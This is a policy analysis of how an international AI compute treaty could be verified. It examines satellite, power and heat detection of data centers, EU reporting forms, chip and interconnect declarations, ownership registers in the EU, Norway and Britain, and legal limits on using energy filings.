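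One estimate puts the practical limit for detecting a site in satellite images at about 10 megawatts, which it equates with 10,000 H100s. At NVIDIA's maximum of 1.275 kilowatts per chip, it would be about 7,800. Such a site would be recognizable by its cooling, because it would need rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled machines for a building that could occupy only about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 3 percent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

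A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of air-cooled equipment found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container whose cooling units look like the ordinary air conditioning that 43 percent of American commercial buildings have.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from one researcher, Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program to classify buildings as data centers. The program recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four, with capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

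The limit is also measured in megawatts rather than computing power. With Vera Rubin racks, 10 megawatts would provide the 8-bit computing speed of about 27,000 H100s. If Koopmanschap and Barten are right about what satellites can detect, each new generation of chips lets a builder hide a more powerful cluster in a building of the same size. They expect better algorithms to add to the problem by reducing the computing developers need for the same capability.

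A utility could easily notice the load from a cluster of 10,000 H100s without knowing that it came from AI chips. Such a cluster draws about 10 megawatts day and night, unlike an office building. Pilz and Heim estimate that only 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide are that large, though Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite the estimate, consider it probably too low. But smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. EIA has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with an estimated total of 10,275 megawatts.

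A one-megawatt AI cluster draws as much power as some large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses. A 100-kilowatt cluster, which could run about 80 H100s, is one of millions of mid-size commercial electricity customers. MIRI's limit of sixteen chips is a fifth of that number, and no method that Koopmanschap and Barten examine in detail would identify such a small cluster from outside.

A server turns practically all its electricity into heat, which is harder to hide than a building's purpose. Wasil and colleagues therefore consider infrared images particularly promising, even for sites that owners have concealed from ordinary cameras. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper on MIRI's proposal, notes that a data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. Such a data center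 would have a distinctive heat signature and need large transmission lines, which satellites can photograph. According to the paper, it is unlikely that any large data center today relies on buried lines.

These arguments concern very large sites. Sixteen H100s give off about 20 kilowatts of heat, roughly the output of one household gas boiler. Infrared images stop being useful somewhere between these two scales, but exactly where is an open question. Koopmanschap and Barten treat visual and infrared images as a single method and base their estimate on visible cooling equipment, so their 10-megawatt figure is not a measured limit for heat detection. Baker and colleagues would use infrared images together with inspections of suspect sites, which seems sensible because a warm roof is not proof that a building contains AI chips.

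A determined state could weaken most of these signals. Wasil and colleagues mention building a data center underground, pumping its heat into a large body of water, or placing it inside a power plant, where neither its electricity use nor its heat would look unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if the owner takes such measures, nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

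Koopmanschap and Barten use production figures rather than electricity to estimate the largest number of chips that might be hidden. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that 20.2 million advanced AI chips exist and has traced 15.7 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place would need almost 1.3 gigawatts, more than the average load of all Ireland's data centers. A single hidden cluster of that size is therefore hard to believe, but fifty clusters of 20,000 chips each are more plausible. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips from the factory to relying on searches for secret buildings, partly because developers may learn to train one model across many sites.

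### Checking a declaration against a filing

Power figures are most useful for refuting physically impossible declarations. Suppose sales records show that a state's companies bought 10,000 H100s, and the state has moved them to a secret site. It cannot leave them out of its declaration because of the sales records, so it falsely declares that they are in the colocation data center with 6,000 kilowatts of equipment. But 10,000 H100s need 12,750 kilowatts, more than twice what the operator reported. To hide the discrepancy, the operator would have to exaggerate its power and energy figures as well, and the utility's meter readings could then expose the exaggeration.

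Concealment at a known site is harder to catch. If the state declares only 1,000 H100s in the same building, they account for 1,275 kilowatts, and the remaining 4,725 could be powering as many as 3,700 more or none. Inspectors can't tell which from the filing, but they can calculate how many undeclared chips the site could power. A treaty body that can carry out only a few inspections a year could rank all registered sites by that number. A 100-megawatt site that declares no chips could power about 78,000 H100s, while a two-megawatt site could power fewer than 1,600, so the inspectors would visit the larger one first.

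## Adding chips and interconnects to the reporting form

Power figures put an upper bound on what a site can contain, but a compute declaration needs to describe the hardware directly. The EU form comes close to collecting this information with two groups of indicators, a capacity score for servers and four figures on the site's data connections.

### The server capacity score

The score, named CSERV in the European Commission's 2024 regulation, is the sum of the performance scores of all the servers at a site. Those scores come from a benchmark called SERT, the Server Efficiency Rating Tool. SPEC, a consortium that writes tests for computers, developed SERT to measure how much ordinary work a server does and how much power it needs. The tool reports results for seven processor tests, two memory tests, two storage tests and one mixed test, according to DIGITALEUROPE (2016). The processor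 tests include compressing, encrypting and sorting data. CSERV uses only the performance results, so it rises with the number and speed of the servers.

None of these tests measures an AI chip. According to SPEC's description, the hardware summary in a SERT result file lists processors, memory and storage devices, but has no entry for accelerators. In September 2024 SPEC reported that a third version of SERT was in development, with machine learning and GPU stress tests among its target workloads. CSERV will continue to measure only ordinary processors until manufacturers publish scores from such a version.

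Manufacturers declare their scores under Regulation (EU) 2019/424, which sets environmental design rules for servers. The regulation excludes machines with more than four processor sockets, server appliances, fully fault-tolerant servers, network servers, small-scale and embedded servers, and "large servers", which arrive as pre-assembled racks with many input and output slots. It covers high-performance servers, including machines for deep learning, but exempts them from its efficiency minimums. Testers remove any add-in cards that carry accelerators before measuring a server.

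CSERV uses that regulation's definition of a server but does not mention the regulation's exclusions, so it is unclear whether operators should count the excluded machines. If a server has no declared score, the operator may look one up in a table of processor part numbers. If no recognised method exists, the operator must use the declared configuration that most closely matches the server. A server with eight H100 chips also contains two ordinary processors, so its closest match could be a two-processor machine with no AI chips.

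Suppose two sites each have 1,000 servers with the same pair of ordinary processors, but the servers at one site also have eight H100s each. If both operators use the table, the sites get equal scores, even though one has 8,000 AI chips and the other has none. An analyst could get a clue from installed power, since the AI site needs 10,200 kilowatts and the other perhaps 1,000. A low score per kilowatt therefore suggests AI hardware, although a site full of storage equipment would also score low per kilowatt.

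The score also covers a different date and a different set of machines from the power figure. Operators report the servers in place on 31 December "of the reporting year", which presumably means the year the report covers. For the site that adds 6,000 kilowatts of servers in October, the form would show an average power of 3,500 kilowatts next to a score for everything installed by the end of the year. EUDCA notes that only servers installed after 6 June 2024 must be included, so an operator can leave out a large H100 cluster bought in 2023. Colocation operators may also extrapolate from new servers that account for 90 percent of the power of all new servers. At a site with 6,000 kilowatts of new servers, the other 10 percent is 600 kilowatts, which could run about 470 H100s.

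The European Commission's March 2026 draft annexes left CSERV unchanged and did not put it on the public label. Uptime Intelligence regretted in *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) that the label does not address the efficiency of IT infrastructure.

### Bandwidth and traffic

The four traffic indicators are the incoming and outgoing bandwidth, in gigabytes per second, and the amount of data that enters and leaves in a year, in exabytes (10¹⁸ bytes). They describe the site's external connections, which have little to do with the links between its chips. An H100 server typically has eight network ports of 400 gigabits per second, one for each chip, for a total of 400 gigabytes per second. None of this traffic has to leave the building.

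Training a model does not need much outside traffic either. A training set of 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes up about 60 terabytes, or 0.00006 exabytes. A site with a connection of 10 gigabytes per second could receive it in less than two hours and then train for months without receiving more data. A video-streaming site could report thousands of times as much traffic without having any AI chips.

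The March draft deleted all four indicators. The European Commission explained that the label would not use them and that some operators found them difficult to report. Mondaq's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) reports that the text adopted in September keeps the deletion. If that text takes effect, the form will no longer have any field about networks. A treaty would lose only weak evidence, because the old figures did not show where the connections led.

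### What to ask about chips

The form needs the exact model of each AI chip, since general terms such as "GPU" cover very different hardware. Ten thousand of the chips in GB200 racks, for example, have about as much computing power as 25,000 H100s. NVIDIA's H200 computes as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so a large model fits on fewer chips.

The count should include spare and broken chips, listed separately from those in service. Otherwise an owner could store working chips as "spares" and install them after an inspection. The form should also name the owner of each group of chips.

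Arrival and removal dates matter because a large training run can fit between two yearly counts. At 40 percent of full speed, 50,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. With the dates, a treaty body can calculate how long each group of chips was available and the largest run that group could have completed.

Serial numbers allow inspectors to check a sample of a large stock instead of counting whole halls. If 5 percent of the chips on a list are missing from the site, a random sample of 60 entries has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). To find undeclared chips, the inspectors would choose chips in the hall and look for their numbers on the list.

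### What to ask about interconnects

In a large training run, each group of chips holds a copy of the same model and works on a different part of the data. After each step, the groups pause to combine their results, and the length of the pause depends on the bandwidth available to each chip.

Take a model with 100 billion parameters, or weights. At two bytes per parameter, each copy produces 200 gigabytes of corrections per step. If a copy is spread over 64 chips, each chip has about 3.1 gigabytes of corrections and, with a common method of combining them, sends about twice that amount. At 400 gigabits per second this takes an eighth of a second, but at 10 gigabits per second it takes five seconds. If the calculation itself takes five seconds, the slow network doubles the length of the run. (Engineers can hide some of the delay by sending data while the chips are still calculating.)

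The form should ask for bandwidth per chip both within a server or rack and between servers or racks. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with the other chips in its server, 18 times as much as through its 400-gigabit network port. If the form asked for only one number, some operators would report the internal figure and others the network figure.

The next field is the largest number of chips that can work as one cluster, which limits the speed of a single run. The treaty would have to set a minimum bandwidth for chips to count as one cluster, since almost any two computers can exchange some data. The number should be based on the network as wired on the date of the declaration. The form should also include planned connections, because an owner might be able to join two separate networks within weeks.

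Finally, the form should list each high-capacity link to another site, with the link's capacity and the other site's identifier. Two data centers that are each below a treaty limit could together exceed it, and a fast private connection between them is a sign that they may be training one model.

### A sample declaration

The table describes an invented site with 40 megawatts of IT equipment at the end of 2026. Hall A opened in March 2024 with H100 servers, and hall B opened on 1 October 2026 with GB200 racks. The figures assume 10.2 kilowatts per H100 server and 120 kilowatts per GB200 rack, plus network, storage and ordinary servers. They also assume an average load of 70 percent and a PUE of 1.25. The last column shows the EU filing for 2026 under the 2024 rules, if the operator treats both halls as one data center.

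| Field | Hall A | Hall B | EU form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Address and coordinates | Same address | Municipal code |
| Owner of the chips | The site's operator | A cloud company | No field |
| AI chips | 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers | 14,400 chips in 200 GB200 racks | No field; CSERV covers ordinary processors and may omit hall A |
| H100-equivalents (8-bit) | 10,000 | 36,400 | No field |
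| Date of arrival | 1 March 2024 | 1 October 2026 | Month the site opened: March 2024 |
| Planned removal | 640 chips in April 2027 | None | No field |
| Serial numbers | List of 10,000 | List of 14,400 | No field |
| Bandwidth per chip between servers or racks | 400 gigabits/s | 400 gigabits/s | No field |
| Largest cluster at that bandwidth | 10,000 chips | 14,400 chips | No field |
| Link between the halls | 1,600 gigabits/s to hall B | 1,600 gigabits/s to hall A | No field |
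| Links to other sites | None | 800 gigabits/s to the cloud company's site 60 km away | Average incoming bandwidth of 50 gigabytes/s, with no destination |
| Installed IT power | 14,000 kW on 31 December | 26,000 kW on 31 December | 20,500 kW, averaged over the year |
| IT energy in 2026 | 86 GWh | 40 GWh | 126 GWh (157.5 GWh including cooling and other overhead) |

The EU filing contains no mistakes and, with about 6,100 full-load hours, would pass the plausibility checks. Yet an analyst relying on it would badly underestimate the site's compute. Even if all 20,500 kilowatts went to GB200 racks, that would power only 170 racks, or about 31,000 H100-equivalents, while the site actually has 46,400.

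The interconnect rows show how much of that total can work on one model. At 40 percent of full speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 290 days in hall A and about 80 days in hall B. (GB200 racks have roughly the same advantage over H100s with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones.) If the halls worked together without delay, the run would take 63 days. The 1,600-gigabit link can carry the 200 gigabytes of corrections from the earlier example in one second, so a five-second step would take six seconds and the run about 76 days. That is only slightly faster than hall B alone, so joining the halls would hardly be worth the trouble for the owner, although it would put all 24,400 chips into one cluster.

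The two halls would count as one set under MIRI's draft, and as one cluster under the proposed American rule if their link qualified as data-center networking. But neither owner would have had to report anything under the American rule, because the halls' combined speed is less than half the threshold.

### Customers' hardware

The operator of a colocation data center may be unable to fill in the chip fields. The EU's 2024 regulation allowed such operators to report server data for only part of their floor area in the first two rounds. The March draft would make this allowance permanent, a change DLA Piper attributes to the difficulty of obtaining confidential data from tenants.

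Floor area is a poor measure of coverage for AI hardware. If the sample site has 10,000 square metres of computer rooms and each GB200 rack needs three square metres, including the space around it, the 200 racks in hall B would occupy 6 percent of the floor but use 60 percent of the installed power. The operator could leave out every chip in that hall and still report 94 percent coverage.

The solution is to require customers to report their own chips and operators to report the power each customer has contracted, which operators already know because they bill for it. An official can then compare the two. If customers at a site with 6,000 kilowatts of equipment file inventories that account for 4,800, the other 1,200 could power at most about 940 H100s, and each customer's contracted power would show the official whom to ask first. Anonymous collection, which the EU rules permit, would prevent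 this comparison unless the operator gave each customer a code that officials could trace.

### Changes from month to month

An inventory of a large cluster is out of date almost as soon as the owner completes it. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, the sample site would replace about 120 chips a month if every fault led to a replacement. Companies also add new racks and sell old servers.

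This is mainly a bookkeeping problem. The owner would file a full inventory once and then report changes, so that for each model:

closing stock = opening stock + arrivals − removals

If nothing else changes, hall A will have 10,000 − 640 = 9,360 H100s after the planned removal in April 2027. Most of the replacements leave the count unchanged and change only the serial numbers, which the owner's maintenance system can export automatically.

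Nuclear safeguards use a similar system, in which states with comprehensive safeguards agreements report changes in their stocks of nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency within 30 days of the end of the month. A compute treaty could use the same monthly schedule for small changes and require earlier notice for large movements. It would still need periodic physical counts, because chips can be missing even when the ledger balances.

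### Training across several sites

The hardest objection to the interconnect fields is that developers may not need fast links between sites. If two sites combined the 200 gigabytes of corrections after every five-second step, even an 800-gigabit link would add two seconds each time. But *DiLoCo* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, reported that separate groups of chips could train a language model well while exchanging results only once every 500 steps. At that interval, a 10-gigabit link would add 160 seconds to about 2,500 seconds of calculation, or 6 percent.

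Many businesses have connections this fast, so a form that covers only high-capacity links would miss such a run. The DiLoCo experiments used models with at most 400 million parameters, and the method may work less well for the largest AI models. But a treaty could hardly rely on that, since developers have a commercial reason to improve the method.

A better safeguard is to apply the treaty limit to the total chips one owner controls across all sites, as well as to each cluster. The link field would then help inspectors decide which sites to examine together. This works only if every form identifies the owner reliably, and only for sites large enough that they have to file, so an owner with hundreds of small unregistered rooms would escape both checks.

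### Campuses that file in parts

Separate filings for the data centers on a campus can split one cluster among several reports. If the operator of the sample site treated its halls as two data centers, the power figures would become more accurate, because hall B's report would cover only the three months in which it had 26,000 kilowatts installed. But unless the filings recorded the link between the halls, nobody could tell from them that all 24,400 chips could work together.

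A shared identifier would solve this without changing who files. Each cluster would have its own number, and every filing would list the clusters that extend into the building and the chips each one has there. An official could then add up a cluster's chips across buildings without counting any twice. The operators would have to agree on the number, which is easy when one company runs the whole campus. When several companies run it, the owner of the chips should assign the number.

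### Existing records of chips

Governments could check these forms against the records of chipmakers, server makers and customs offices, which already contain much of the same information. Sales records are probably the most complete source. NVIDIA and the companies that build servers with its chips know the models, quantities and first buyers, and they need serial numbers for warranty claims. But sales records become less useful over time, because owners can resell servers or move them to another country. Customs records show some of those movements, but customs codes generally group AI servers with other computers.

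Export licences contain better information about the destination, because an application to the US Commerce Department names the buyer, the final user, the product and the quantity. But most shipments within the United States and to Europe need no licence, so licence files would contain little about the sample site. The department's "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing to most of the world, but the department withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. In January 2026 the department began considering applications to sell chips such as the H200 to China case by case, which should produce records of the approved sales.

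A chip registry would connect these records. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) discusses a proposed international registry to which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an AI chip. MIRI's draft treaty would achieve something similar through its member states' inventories. Registration of new chips could begin at the few factories that make them, but chips already sold would have to be registered by their present owners, some of whom might not come forward.

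A registry records where a chip should be, and location verification would check whether it is there. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require location verification for export-controlled chips within 180 days of enactment. Exporters would have to notify the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it. The bill had not become law by the start of 2026. Reuters reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built location software that customers could choose to install.

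The usual way to check a chip's location is to send it a coded question from a server at a known location and measure how long the answer takes to arrive. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of two milliseconds or less means that the chip is at most 200 kilometres away by cable. This can show that the chips in hall B have not been moved to another continent, but it cannot distinguish hall B from hall A or from the cloud company's other site 60 kilometres away.

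## Recording who runs and uses the computers

A compute declaration would name the operator of the site, the owner of the chips and the main user, which may be three different companies. Energy registers list only the companies that an energy authority might need to contact, so most of these names would have to come from other records.

### Three kinds of operator

The European Commission's 2024 regulation defines one kind of operator for each of the three types of data center. An AI developer that trains models in a building it runs only for itself is an enterprise operator, and a cloud company that rents out servers in a building it runs is a co-hosting operator. A colocation operator sells space, security, network access, power and cooling, but does not manage its customers' equipment.

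The operator's name usually identifies the main user of an enterprise site, and at a co-hosting site it identifies the cloud provider. At a colocation site it identifies neither, and colocation sites made up more than half of the first filings. The operator is whoever manages the entire site, so a cloud firm whose servers fill nine tenths of a colocation site is still a customer. Operators have to indicate whether a colocation site also offers co-hosting services, but the form has no field for the names of colocation or co-hosting customers.

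The definition of a colocation customer covers only someone who both owns and manages equipment in the building. If a finance company owns the chips and leases them to a cloud firm that manages them, neither company fits the definition.

The form asks for the owner of the data center, but the regulation does not define "owner". Where one company owns the building and another owns the power and cooling equipment, an operator could reasonably enter either. The form also does not ask for the parent company, so a group that runs ten sites through ten subsidiaries can appear as ten unrelated operators, even though a treaty limit on what one entity controls would apply to their combined chips. The European Commission's March 2026 draft does not change the definitions of operators and customers.

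### Anonymous figures from customers

Colocation customers presumably welcome the option of giving the operator their figures anonymously, because the operator may also be a competitor. The missing names hardly matter for an energy total, but they would matter if a treaty limited how many chips each owner could have. Suppose the limit is 10,000 chips, and three colocation data centers each house a customer with 4,000 H100s. At 1.275 kilowatts per chip, the servers need 5,100 kilowatts at each site and 15,300 in all, whether the customers are three companies or one. Three separate owners would be well within the limit, while a single owner would have 12,000 chips and exceed it by 2,000, but the anonymous filings would be the same in both cases.

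Anonymity also makes mistakes harder to correct. If only eight of ten customers reply, the operator does not know which two to remind. It can use its own meters to fill in the missing energy figures, but not to find out who owns the chips. If a customer reports an impossible number of chips, officials do not know whom to ask about it.

The March draft keeps the anonymous option but seems to make clearer that operators may also collect the figures by name. A compute declaration would need figures collected by name.

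### One cluster and five companies

Suppose the colocation data center in the earlier examples, with 6,000 kilowatts of equipment, contains a cluster of 4,000 H100s. A property fund owns the building, and a colocation company runs it. The chips belong to a special-purpose company, which investors created only to borrow money and hold this one asset. A cloud firm leases the chips from the special-purpose company, pays the colocation company for space and power, and rents the whole cluster to an AI developer for two years.

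Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that investors in the AI company xAI were planning a special-purpose company that would buy NVIDIA chips and rent them to xAI.

The table shows which of the five names would appear in an EU filing, in a survey of data-center companies such as the planned American Form EIA-872, and in the records used to compile a meter-based statistic such as Ireland's.

| Company | EU database | Company survey | Meter-based statistic |
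|---|---|---|---|
| Property fund (building) | Yes, as owner | Only if the form asks about the landlord | Only if it holds the electricity account |
| Colocation company (operation) | Yes, as operator | Yes, as respondent | Probably, as account holder |
| Special-purpose company (chips) | No | Only if the form asks who owns the equipment | No |
| Cloud firm (lease of the chips) | No | Only if it receives the form too, or the form asks about tenants | No |
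| AI developer (use) | No | Only if the form asks about end users | No |

A survey that reached both the colocation company and the cloud firm could also count the cluster twice, unless the form specified which of them should report leased space. The Irish method could miss the site if the electricity account were in the property fund's name.

If the cloud firm had instead bought the building and the chips itself, the EU filing would name it as both owner and operator, even though the site would have the same chips and draw the same power. How visible a company is in the database therefore depends partly on the legal and financial structure of the purchase.

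### The EU's cybersecurity register

Cybersecurity law is the most obvious source for identifying the cloud firm. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires providers of data-center and cloud services, among others, to register with national authorities. It generally applies to companies that have at least 50 employees, or whose turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. Registrants supply their name, the addresses of their main and other legal establishments in the EU, contact details, the countries they serve and their internet address ranges. National authorities pass on everything except the internet addresses to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which keeps a common registry.

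In the example, the colocation company and the cloud firm would both have to register if they are large enough. The property fund and the special-purpose company would not, because the directive's list of services does not include owning a building or leasing out chips. The AI developer would have to register only if it sold a listed service itself. Companies that run data centers purely for their own use do not count as data-center providers.

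The registry is organised by company rather than by building, and most of its addresses are offices. An official who wanted to know who uses the 4,000 H100s could get a list of cloud firms active in the country, but would have to ask each firm whether it rents space at that site.

The national lists are also recent. Governments had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and many were late. Germany's law took effect in December 2025, so companies there registered mainly in 2026. In January 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to make compliance easier.

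### Norway's customer lists

Norway, which is outside the EU, comes closest to recording customers. Its rules took effect in January 2025, and existing operators had until that July to register with the Norwegian Communications Authority, Nkom. According to Gimmingsrud, Oddbjørnsen and Bernt (2025), in *TMT 2025*, the duty to register covers everyone who sells data-center services, whatever the size of the site. It also covers sites that companies run for themselves, if their subscribed power exceeds 0.5 megawatts, but not those of the armed forces, the police or the Police Security Service. A commercial data center with only sixteen H100s would therefore have to register in Norway, but not in the EU database.

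Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Forskrift om datasenter* (2024) lists the eleven items on the registration form. They include the operator's name and company number, the physical location of its data centers, the subscribed power, and any Norwegian public bodies among its customers. Operators also estimate what percentage of their electricity will go to cryptocurrency mining. Nkom could use this as a precedent for requesting the percentage that goes to AI. Operators have to report changes within two weeks, whereas the EU form is yearly.

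Norway extended the rules on 1 July 2026. According to CMS's *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation* (2026), the registration must include the owner of the building. Operators must also keep an up-to-date list of their customers, with names, contact details and the location of each customer's equipment. One reason, according to the Norwegian Government's *An industry that contributes to a more secure and prepared Norway*, is espionage-like cases in which state actors posed as legitimate businesses to rent servers in Norway and used them to attack targets there and abroad.

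If the example site were in Norway, the register would list the property fund and the colocation company, and the colocation company's customer list would show the cloud firm and where its racks are. The AI developer would be missing because it is a customer of the cloud firm, not the colocation company. The special-purpose company would probably be missing too, since the customer list doesn't cover the owners of equipment that customers lease.

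Operators also keep the customer lists. Nkom, the security services and the police can require details about specified customers under certain conditions, but do not receive the whole list. The Norwegian Government's *Forslag til endringer i datasenterforskriften (nasjonal sikkerhet og kriminalitetsbekjempelse i datasentre)* (2025), the consultation paper for the change, asked for the location of equipment only "where relevant", and a customer who rents virtual servers has no equipment of its own to locate.

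### The British bill

The UK government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill in November 2025, and the House of Commons gave it a second reading in January 2026. As introduced, the bill would apply cybersecurity regulation to data centers with a rated IT load of at least one megawatt, or at least ten megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Their operators would have to identify themselves to a regulator. The government planned for the main duties to take effect later, through further regulations.

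The higher limit for enterprise sites would work poorly in a treaty. An AI developer could run about 7,000 H100s in its own building, with nine megawatts of IT load, and not be covered by the rules, while a colocation company with a much smaller building would be. British rules already require all but small cloud providers to register with the Information Commissioner's Office, so officials could identify both the colocation company and the cloud firm in the example. But these records, like the EU's registry, would not link the cloud firm to the building.

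### Companies and the people behind them

The special-purpose company is easier to find in financial records. A legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code that belongs to one company and is the same in every country. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, a nonprofit, publishes the name, address and national company number behind each code. Companies of any size can apply. They need an LEI mainly to trade securities and derivatives, so a special-purpose company that issues bonds would probably have one, while a privately owned AI developer might not.

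LEI records also name a company's direct and ultimate parents, but only if those parents include the company in their consolidated accounts. Investors often design special-purpose companies to keep debt out of another company's accounts. The record for the company that owns the 4,000 H100s may therefore show no parent, even if all of that company's income comes from the cloud firm.

EU governments keep beneficial-ownership registers to combat money laundering. These registers generally list the individuals who own more than 25 percent of a company or control it in some other way. If five investors each own 20 percent of the special-purpose company and none controls it by other means, the register lists its senior managers instead. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners, so a Delaware company that owns chips in Europe may not appear in any beneficial-ownership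 register.

None of these records would reveal the AI developer, whose only connection with the chips is a rental contract. The cloud firm holds that contract and bills the developer, so its customer records are the natural source for the main user's name, just as the colocation company's customer records are for the name of the cloud firm.

The table summarises the registers as they would apply to the example.

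| Register | State in 2026 | Threshold | Names from the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | In force; some national lists still new | Usually 50 employees, or turnover and balance sheet above €10 million | Colocation company, cloud firm |
| Norwegian register | In force; extended on 1 July | None for commercial sites; 0.5 MW of subscribed power for others | Property fund, colocation company; cloud firm in the operator's own list |
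| British cybersecurity rules | Bill had its second reading in January; cloud providers already register | 1 MW of rated IT load; 10 MW for enterprise sites | Colocation company under the bill; cloud firm under existing rules |
| LEI records | In use worldwide | None, but many companies have no need for a code | Any of the five that has applied, with parents that consolidate it |
| EU beneficial-ownership registers | In use, with national differences | More than 25 percent, or control by other means | People behind each company registered in the EU |

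### A number for each site

Matching these records by name would be slow and unreliable. The same building might be listed by a marketing name in the EU database, a street address in a national register and a subsidiary's name in the utility's files. If such differences affected 5 percent of the 2,199 data centers that the assessors estimated for the EU, officials would have to investigate about 110 registered buildings that looked unregistered.

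The EU database already gives each data center a suitable unique code, the ReferenceID, although the 2024 regulation does not mention it. The European Commission's *Frequently asked questions on the European database on data centres* (2024) describes the code, which is meant to let officials follow the same physical site from year to year even if its name, operator or contact address changes.

In the suggested format, a data center's code looks like LU-0001-001. The letters stand for the country, here Luxembourg. The next four digits identify the operator, and the government assigns them from its list of companies that have to report. The operator chooses the last three digits for each of its data centers. Governments may use a different format. They may also let operators invent the whole code, and an operator may then have to guess which codes are still free.

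The suggested format puts the operator's number inside the site's number, which causes a problem when a data center changes hands. Suppose operator 0001 sells the data center to operator 0002. If the new operator changes the code to LU-0002-001, the link to earlier filings is lost. If it keeps the old code, the first part identifies the wrong company. For a treaty, keeping the old code is much better, because a separate field can record the operator while the site's number never changes.

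A typing error could also make one data center appear as two. When an operator uploads a file in the mode that adds entries, the database leaves existing codes alone and treats any new code as a new data center, so one mistyped digit could create a second entry for the same building. Checking each new code against the site's location and opening date would catch most such mistakes.

The operator numbers are national, and the suggested format has no way to link one company's numbers across countries. A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) would link them, and governments could collect it when they open an operator's account. In Ireland, for instance, the ministry must enter details supplied by the operator before it can approve an account, according to the Irish Government's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations*.

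Outsiders would have less information. The public label in the European Commission's March 2026 draft shows the operator's name but not the ReferenceID. Its QR code links to the label's page in the database. If that page kept the same address every year, the address could serve as a public site number.

If each site had a permanent number and each company had an LEI, a declaration could describe the example as a set of dated entries. The property fund has owned site LU-0001-001 since 2019, and the colocation company has run it since 2021. The special-purpose company has owned 4,000 H100s there since March 2026, and the cloud firm leases them until 2031. The AI developer rents them until March 2028. If another developer takes over the cluster on that date, an official closes the first developer's entry and opens a new one, without changing the building or chip records.

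## Whether energy data may lawfully be used for a treaty

No treaty on AI compute is in force, so this section applies existing law to a proposal. If a European government joined such a treaty, its foreign ministry might have to prepare the first declaration. The energy ministry would already have a record of each data center that filed an energy report. The foreign ministry would need to find out who may read those records, whether a treaty declaration is a permitted use, which sites are legally exempt from reporting, and what information may be sent abroad.

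### Who may read a site's record

Article 5 of the European Commission's 2024 regulation gives each member state access to the filings from its own territory and the Commission access to all of them. Both must keep everything about individual data centers confidential, and the public gets only totals. A French official therefore cannot read a German filing, even if France and Germany have joined the same treaty.

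The regulation gives access to "Member States" without naming a ministry, so an official could argue that it covers the foreign ministry as well as the energy ministry, since both belong to the same state. National law still decides whether the two may exchange company data. If the operator's contact is a named person, data-protection law also applies.

The regulation classifies the filings as commercially sensitive under the EU's rules on public access to documents and to environmental information. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that Microsoft and the industry association DIGITALEUROPE proposed this provision in early 2024, and that the Commission adopted it almost word for word. The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal.

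The secrecy clause may be repealed or struck down. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that it could violate EU transparency rules, in particular the EU's obligations under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information. One of them, Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam, thinks authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection. *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2026 to scrap the clause. If a court struck it down, treaty partners might get some sites' energy and water figures the same way journalists would. The convention would help little with chip counts, which are hardly environmental information.

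The rating regulation of September 2026 would make slightly more of the records public. According to Infocom, the adopted text keeps each site's data confidential except for what appears on the public label, in the form shown there. So if the label gives installed power as a size class, as in the March draft, the exact number of kilowatts remains confidential.

Some members of Parliament want more disclosure. In the industry committee on 10 November, the Spanish social democrat Nicolás González Casares called for consumption figures for every site, as Miljö & Utveckling's *EU-parlamentariker ifrågasätter datacentersekretess* reports. But Parliament can only accept or reject the regulation. If it rejected the text for being too secretive, there would be no labels and the stricter 2024 confidentiality clause would stay in force.

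### Whether a treaty is a permitted purpose

The European Commission created the reporting form under Article 33(3) of the Energy Efficiency Directive, which lets it set up a scheme for rating the sustainability of data centers. A recital in the Commission's 2024 regulation says more broadly that the filings should help member states and the Commission plan and make decisions openly and on the basis of evidence. None of the regulation's articles expressly forbids a government from using the filings internally for other purposes.

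The official therefore has a reasonable case for using the database to find operators' names and contact details. The government would then ask the operators about their chips under a separate law. The case for copying the filings into a declaration is much weaker, because doing so would disclose the filings.

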